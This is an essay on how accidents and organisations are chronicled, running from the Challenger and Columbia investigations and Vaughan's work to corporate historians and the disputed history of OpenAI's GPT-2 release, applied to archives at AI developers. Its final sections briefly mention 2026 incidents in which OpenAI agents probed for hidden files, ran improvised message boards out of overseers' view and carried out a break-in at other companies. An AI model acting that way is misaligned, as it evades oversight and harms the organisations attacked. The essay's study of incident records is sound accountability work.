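The commission's mistakes had ordinary causes. The president had given it about three months. Fifteen working engineers took part in the final discussion, but the investigators were looking for witnesses who could explain bad decisions, so they called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Members searched the documents by name and key word, so they saw each memo without the ones around it. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR had a similar weakness, because OpenAI chose them by searching for signs of intrusion.

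Vaughan had much more time. She was a tenured professor, and her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, came out in 1996, ten years after the accident. She waited until 1992 to interview the five most important managers, when she could ask about matters the commission had not known to raise. But she could not have written the book without the commission. She corrected its account with evidence that only it could have obtained, because it had the power to demand every document about the boosters.

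### Does understanding excuse?

Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. They corrected minor facts, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had opposed the launch more forcefully than anyone, and an explanation that relies so heavily on shared culture doesn't easily account for someone who resisted that culture.

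The others' approval is weaker support than it looks, because they had been publicly accused of misconduct and had reason to welcome a book that called it a mistake. Some of Vaughan's evidence comes from interviews after the accident, when managers had good reason to say they had followed the rules. Her strongest evidence is therefore the engineering charts from before the accident, because the people who made them were not yet defending a fatal launch.

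Following the rules also doesn't prove that a decision was reasonable. NASA's rules let one manager waive the same constraint before every flight for months while the fault remained. An AI developer could likewise follow its incident plan exactly and still be at fault for writing a weak plan. Vaughan's research is good evidence against deliberate wrongdoing, but it leaves open how much blame people deserve for a mistake they could have seen.

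### History as a cause of the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003, a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's engineers had asked for satellite pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused, believing any repairs could wait until it landed.

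Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, read Vaughan's book about two weeks later. His board invited her to testify in April and later put her on its staff. She recalls in *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) that when she proposed treating NASA's past as one of the causes, Gehman replied, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." She offered to write a draft showing how it could be both. The board accepted the draft in July, and it became chapter 8, "History As Cause", of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

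The chapter compares the two accidents step by step. Foam strikes followed the same pattern as the O-ring problems. The shuttle's designers had not allowed for them, but it flew safely after the first ones, and engineers came to treat them as routine. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for repairs, so it saw foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented a booster rocket. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's next flight, in which the shuttle was destroyed.

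History was also a cause in another way. Years of decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders had cut budgets, moved work to contractors and weakened the people who checked safety. NASA had reorganised after Challenger, but later managers undid many of the changes.

The board tried to avoid the moral weakness that Boisjoly had seen in Vaughan's book. It wrote that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing them. It also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because players of that game know that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff thought they had analysed the danger and found it small.

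The board's chairman had just read Vaughan's book about Challenger, copies were circulating in the board's offices before she arrived, and early drafts of the report already used her terms. This might have led the board to find a repeat of Challenger, but it also looked for evidence that could have contradicted her theory. Its staff studied other faults from the same years in which NASA had stopped flights to make repairs, to see why it had treated foam differently. They also found a difference between the accidents, which Vaughan describes in a history volume published by NASA. Worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, but there was no such series about foam. When Vaughan testified, she had seen no evidence that the schedule directly affected decisions about Columbia, but an investigator on the board's staff later found some.

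Historians can also find gaps in accident reports. In the same NASA volume, Alexander Brown, a historian of technology, compared the official reports on three fatal NASA accidents and found that they explained managers' decisions by their history and culture, but treated engineering as if it had neither. Engineers at Boeing, for example, had predicted the effect of the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia with a computer model whose limits they didn't understand. AI developers' reports could have the same gap if they explain that a monitor missed something but not how staff came to rely on that monitor.

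### How the Columbia board became more independent

The Columbia board started with much less independence than its report suggests. NASA set it up under a plan written after Challenger, and its first members came mostly from government posts named in that plan. SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*, the briefing paper for a congressional hearing, contrasted the board with the presidentially appointed Challenger commission and recorded concerns that the board was too close to NASA.

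NASA approved a new charter on 18 February, 17 days after the accident. *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, lists what the board had wanted. The board would have its own staff, budget and records, and Gehman could appoint new members. Members who disagreed with the conclusions could publish their own. NASA would receive the report at the same time as Congress, the public and the astronauts' families, so the agency could not soften it first.

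The board continued to use these powers. It grew to 13 members. It moved its documents to a Department of Justice server because it did not want to keep them on a NASA database. It also sent NASA more than 600 written requests for information or action, and each stayed open until the board member who had sent it was satisfied with the answer.

The investigation still depended on NASA in some ways. Congress approved the money to pay the members who did not already work for the government, but NASA administered it. Hundreds of NASA staff also had to help, because few other people understood the shuttle.

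In its appendix, the board thanks NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, for his "full cooperation" over the charter, but the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed* describes him as giving way to pressure from both parties in Congress. The board also writes that when Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove managers involved in Columbia's flight from the inquiry, O'Keefe reassigned several people. According to Defense Daily's *This is a dangerous precedent*, O'Keefe first refused, then changed course after an outcry in which one congressman objected that "you can't investigate yourself". Even a board that was unusually frank about NASA left this quarrel out of the history of its own inquiry.

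These details show that an investigator can gain independence after starting work. METR and Redwood also got more time and data at OpenAI than they had at first, but they relied on OpenAI's willingness and on their own freedom to describe what was missing. Gehman's board had the support of members of Congress, who could embarrass NASA and cut its budget.

Vaughan gave up some independence when she joined the board. She signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the board owned her text and could edit or discard it. Thirteen members spent four hours going through it line by line. They cut, among other things, a sentence that named three middle managers and said responsibility reached higher than them. She writes that none of her main points disappeared. She also admits that she hid her new position from reporters who were still calling her as an outside expert, and that she felt this was a breach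 of trust.

NASA had ignored her book for seven years. "NASA never called," she told the board in April. After her testimony an official called and denied that the two accidents were similar, though he later admitted he had been wrong. A history can be accurate and still have no effect on the organisation it describes. When NASA's leaders asked for her advice, she recommended paying several sociologists and anthropologists to observe the agency from inside, and replacing them every year so they wouldn't adopt its habits.

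### Historians whose employer is the subject

An organisation can also employ its own historian. The United States Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, appointed Richard Hewlett in 1957. Almost everything he needed was secret, so no outsider could have written the history at the time.

Hewlett saw the danger of this arrangement and proposed a committee of outside historians and scientists to advise him. The agency consulted three eminent men, who supported the idea as a way of avoiding "self-serving official history", in the words of Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Commission's Historical Advisory Committee*. The committee worked from 1958 until the agency closed in the mid-1970s. The first volume of the history, *The New World*, came out in 1962.

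Hewlett had access to classified files, but he said officials could change his text. The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* reports this and advises readers to treat his volumes as a "first draft". His advisers could vouch for his standards but couldn't give other historians access to the files, so for years nobody outside could check whether he had chosen fairly from them. Readers of METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic are in a similar position. Official histories of this kind can still be very useful later, when the government releases the documents and other historians can compare them with what the official historian wrote.

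Volkswagen's historian, Manfred Grieger, long had more freedom. In 1996, before joining the company, he co-wrote a book on its use of forced labour under the Nazis. The book included embarrassing information about the Porsche and Piëch families, who still controlled most of Volkswagen's voting shares in 2016. Volkswagen nevertheless employed him for about 18 years, and he let outside researchers and reporters into its archive during that time (Consumerist, *Volkswagen Splits With Researcher It Hired To Chronicle Company’s Nazi Connections*, 2016).

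Grieger then criticised a 2014 study of forced labour at Audi, another company in the Volkswagen group. He argued that it played down Audi's part and its links to the Nazi party. His contract with Volkswagen ended in the autumn of 2016. In an open letter, 75 German academics called this a punishment for his review of the study. The letter, quoted in Newser's *VW's New Headache*, also mentioned talk that Volkswagen had meant to put him on a "short leash".

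Volkswagen denied dismissing him and insisted that it had always examined its past honestly. Neither side would discuss why he left, according to a New York Times article reproduced in History News Network's *More information is coming out about Volkswagen's firing of the historian*. The order of events makes the academics' explanation plausible, but nobody has published inside evidence for it.

Volkswagen continued to fund research into uncomfortable parts of its history. Democracy Now!'s *Volkswagen Faces Accusations as Its Longtime Historian Departs* (2016) reports that the company had commissioned another historian, Christopher Kopper, to study its conduct under Brazil's military dictatorship, after a lawsuit alleged that 12 workers had been tortured at one of its factories. In 2017 Kopper reported that the company's security staff there had worked with the regime's political police.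 A commission like this can produce an honest book, but the company chooses the subject and the timing, and in this case the lawsuit came first. A permanent historian can follow the records to subjects that have not yet led to a lawsuit.

| | Access to records | Who kept the records | Control over the text | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan on Challenger | Large public archive | A presidential commission, then the National Archives | Her own | Tenured professor |
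| Vaughan on Columbia | The board's evidence, including some confidential interviews | The board, with most files due to go to the National Archives | The board's | Temporary |
| Hewlett | Classified files | The agency | Officials could change it | On the staff until 1980 |
| Grieger | Company archive, which he opened to others | The company | Free enough to publish a hostile review | Contract ended after the review |

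A historian needs all four of these, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Full access is little use if the organisation has destroyed the records or can remove what the historian finds. The right to publish is less useful to a historian who may lose their job for using it. Only Vaughan's work on Challenger had all four, and that depended on a disaster, a presidential commission and a university willing to wait ten years.

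### What happened with GPT-2

AI developers have begun to write history too, usually to explain their present policies. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described how the company's views had changed. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive suddenly. On that view, the post explains, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Its example was GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared misuse. By 2025 the company expected progress to be gradual, and preferred to release models step by step and learn from their use.

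According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting the history". Brundage argued that the release of GPT-2 had been gradual, with lessons shared at each stage, and so was an early case of OpenAI's present policy. He also saw a danger in the lesson OpenAI drew, because he thought its post favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence that it posed an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

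The documents from 2019 support Brundage on most points. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 that February, it released a small version and held back the full one. It named specific risks, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, all of which depended on what GPT-2 could already do. It did not argue that the model was close to general intelligence.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* explicitly described a gradual approach, a "staged release" in which the company published larger versions over time and shared the model with research partners. OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and planned to release the full one, with 1,558 million, within months. But it warned that misuse of the current version, or a partner's findings, might change the plan. This closely resembles what OpenAI in 2025 called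 learning from the current system. OpenAI released the full model in November.

The documents also complicate Brundage's account. In February OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It had not committed to releasing the full model in stages. The policy seems to have developed along the way, so presenting the whole release as one plan would slightly oversimplify it.

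OpenAI's idea that GPT-2 was practice for something bigger also has some support. In February the company wrote that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, and in August it predicted that the problems of large models would grow. In 2025 OpenAI could fairly have written that it had been preparing for more powerful systems. But it had also delayed the release because of the risks of GPT-2 itself, and the word "outsized" suggests that these did not justify the delay.

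Whether OpenAI was too cautious is a separate question, and the answer depends on when the decision is judged. In November 2019 OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. Two young researchers had published their own copy of the full model in August, and no obvious disaster followed. So the delay probably prevented little harm, but nobody knew that in February, when OpenAI had to decide. A historian would ask what tests the staff had run by then, what outside experts had told them and how sure they were. The public documents contain only some of this information. They also don't establish whether OpenAI was partly after publicity, as some researchers said they suspected at the time.

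In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz worries about companies that remember GPT-2 only as a time they looked silly. He argues that if AI keeps improving rapidly, a developer that waits to observe harm will always respond too late. That is a good reason to get the history of GPT-2 right, although a single harmless release is weak evidence for any policy.

The disputed passage is only two sentences of a long post. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", which is the opposite of the attitude Brundage feared. The company also stated accurately that it had withheld the model because of possible misuse. Its account is self-serving mainly because its choice of adjective makes the older policy look naive and the newer one wise.

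Brundage also has a stake, since he was defending his own work. But he was one of the few people involved who could still object from memory. By 2025, Dario Amodei, a research leader at OpenAI in 2019, and Jack Clark, then its policy director, had left and co-founded Anthropic. A company can innocently lose its understanding of an old decision when the people who made it leave for a competitor.

### Histories by outsiders

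Journalists have written most of the longer histories of AI companies. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of whom had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book, but Sam Altman spoke to Keach Hagey for her biography of him, *The Optimist*, which came out the same month. So a company can influence its history by choosing whom to talk to, even if it never sees a draft.

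Hao's sources have a selection bias. People who left a company unhappy are more likely to talk to a critical journalist than people who are content there. Many of her sources also spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge their motives. Hao is open about her own position. In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an interview published by IBM, Brodsky quotes her as belonging to "the accountability camp", which regards AI systems mainly as products of institutional power. Brodsky also dates OpenAI's move away from open research to early 2019, around the time it withheld GPT-2. So people have described the same few months as excessive caution, the beginning of careful release and the start of corporate secrecy. Each description could be partly true, because people inside OpenAI may have had different reasons for supporting the decision.

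Outsiders can check the parts of such a book that rest on public data, but if an anonymous source misremembers a meeting, only the others who were there would know. Hao had compared the water that a planned data centre in Chile would use with the local population's consumption. Because the figures were public, the blogger Andy Masley could work out that hers was about a thousand times too high. Hao traced the error to the units in an official document and published a correction.

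By contrast, readers can trace most claims in *The OpenAI Files* to their sources, because it relies mainly on public documents and reporting. Two campaigning groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published this online collection in June 2025. They set out to collect concerns about OpenAI's leadership, structure and safety practices, so they had no reason to include occasions when a manager listened to a warning or delayed a launch. Such a collection can establish that particular things happened but not how typical they were. The Challenger commission made a similar mistake when it called only the engineers who had opposed the launch.

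The records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI come closest to what Vaughan had. They include private emails and diary entries from the company's first years, written by people who did not know how things would turn out or that strangers would read them. Lawyers used legal compulsion to obtain many of these records and took sworn testimony from witnesses such as Ilya Sutskever, neither of which the journalists could have done.

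But lawyers selected these records as evidence in a particular dispute. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its promise to remain a charity, so the documents contain much more about money and control than about how staff handled a worrying test result. In January 2026 Musk's side quoted a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, worried that it would be a lie to promise to stay a non-profit and then change within months. OpenAI replied by publishing more of the surrounding text and accusing Musk of leaving out his own demands for control. The exchange helped readers because each side had a reason to supply what the other had omitted, but nobody did this for subjects that neither side cared about.

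Fear of lawsuits can also discourage people from writing things down, so OpenAI's early years may be better documented than the period when its models became dangerous enough to break into other companies.

### An archive for an AI developer

A historian of the 2026 incidents would want to know whether AI developers had experienced anything like the normalisation of deviance. There are some hints that they had. Agents at OpenAI had probed for hidden files more and more often during training, and had used improvised message boards for about two months before the break-in. After the German wiki became public, the company said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question". NASA had treated foam as a maintenance question. In both cases, the label affected who heard about a problem and how urgently they dealt with it.

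The comparison only suggests where to look. NASA's engineers repeatedly analysed the O-rings and formally decided to accept the damage, whereas some of OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know that the message board existed. That would be a failure to pass on information rather than a habit of accepting a known fault. To tell the two apart, a historian would need the ordinary alerts from spring 2026, the discussions about them and the cases that staff closed without action. A company that keeps only the records of its worst incident will lose most of this.

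Models are part of the record too. Because OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, anyone can still run it and see what it could do. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack, so METR could not run it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the parameters of every model it had released and of those it went on to use significantly inside the company. The promise doesn't give scholars access to the models or cover the messages in which staff discussed how a model was behaving.

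Developers would object that an open archive would give away trade secrets and help people to sue them. Delaying publication would largely deal with the first objection, because AI methods go out of date faster than nuclear weapon designs. A company could let a historian read everything now and publish in five years at little commercial cost. The legal objection is harder to answer, because a court may demand whatever a company keeps for a historian.

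No AI developer has become known for appointing a historian or opening an archive, as Volkswagen did, but one could have hired an archivist without announcing it. It would take a systematic search of the developers to find out. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic resembles Vaughan's proposal for observers inside NASA in some ways. But METR assesses risks and incidents there as they arise, and a historian would also need the right to come back years later and read what staff wrote to one another.
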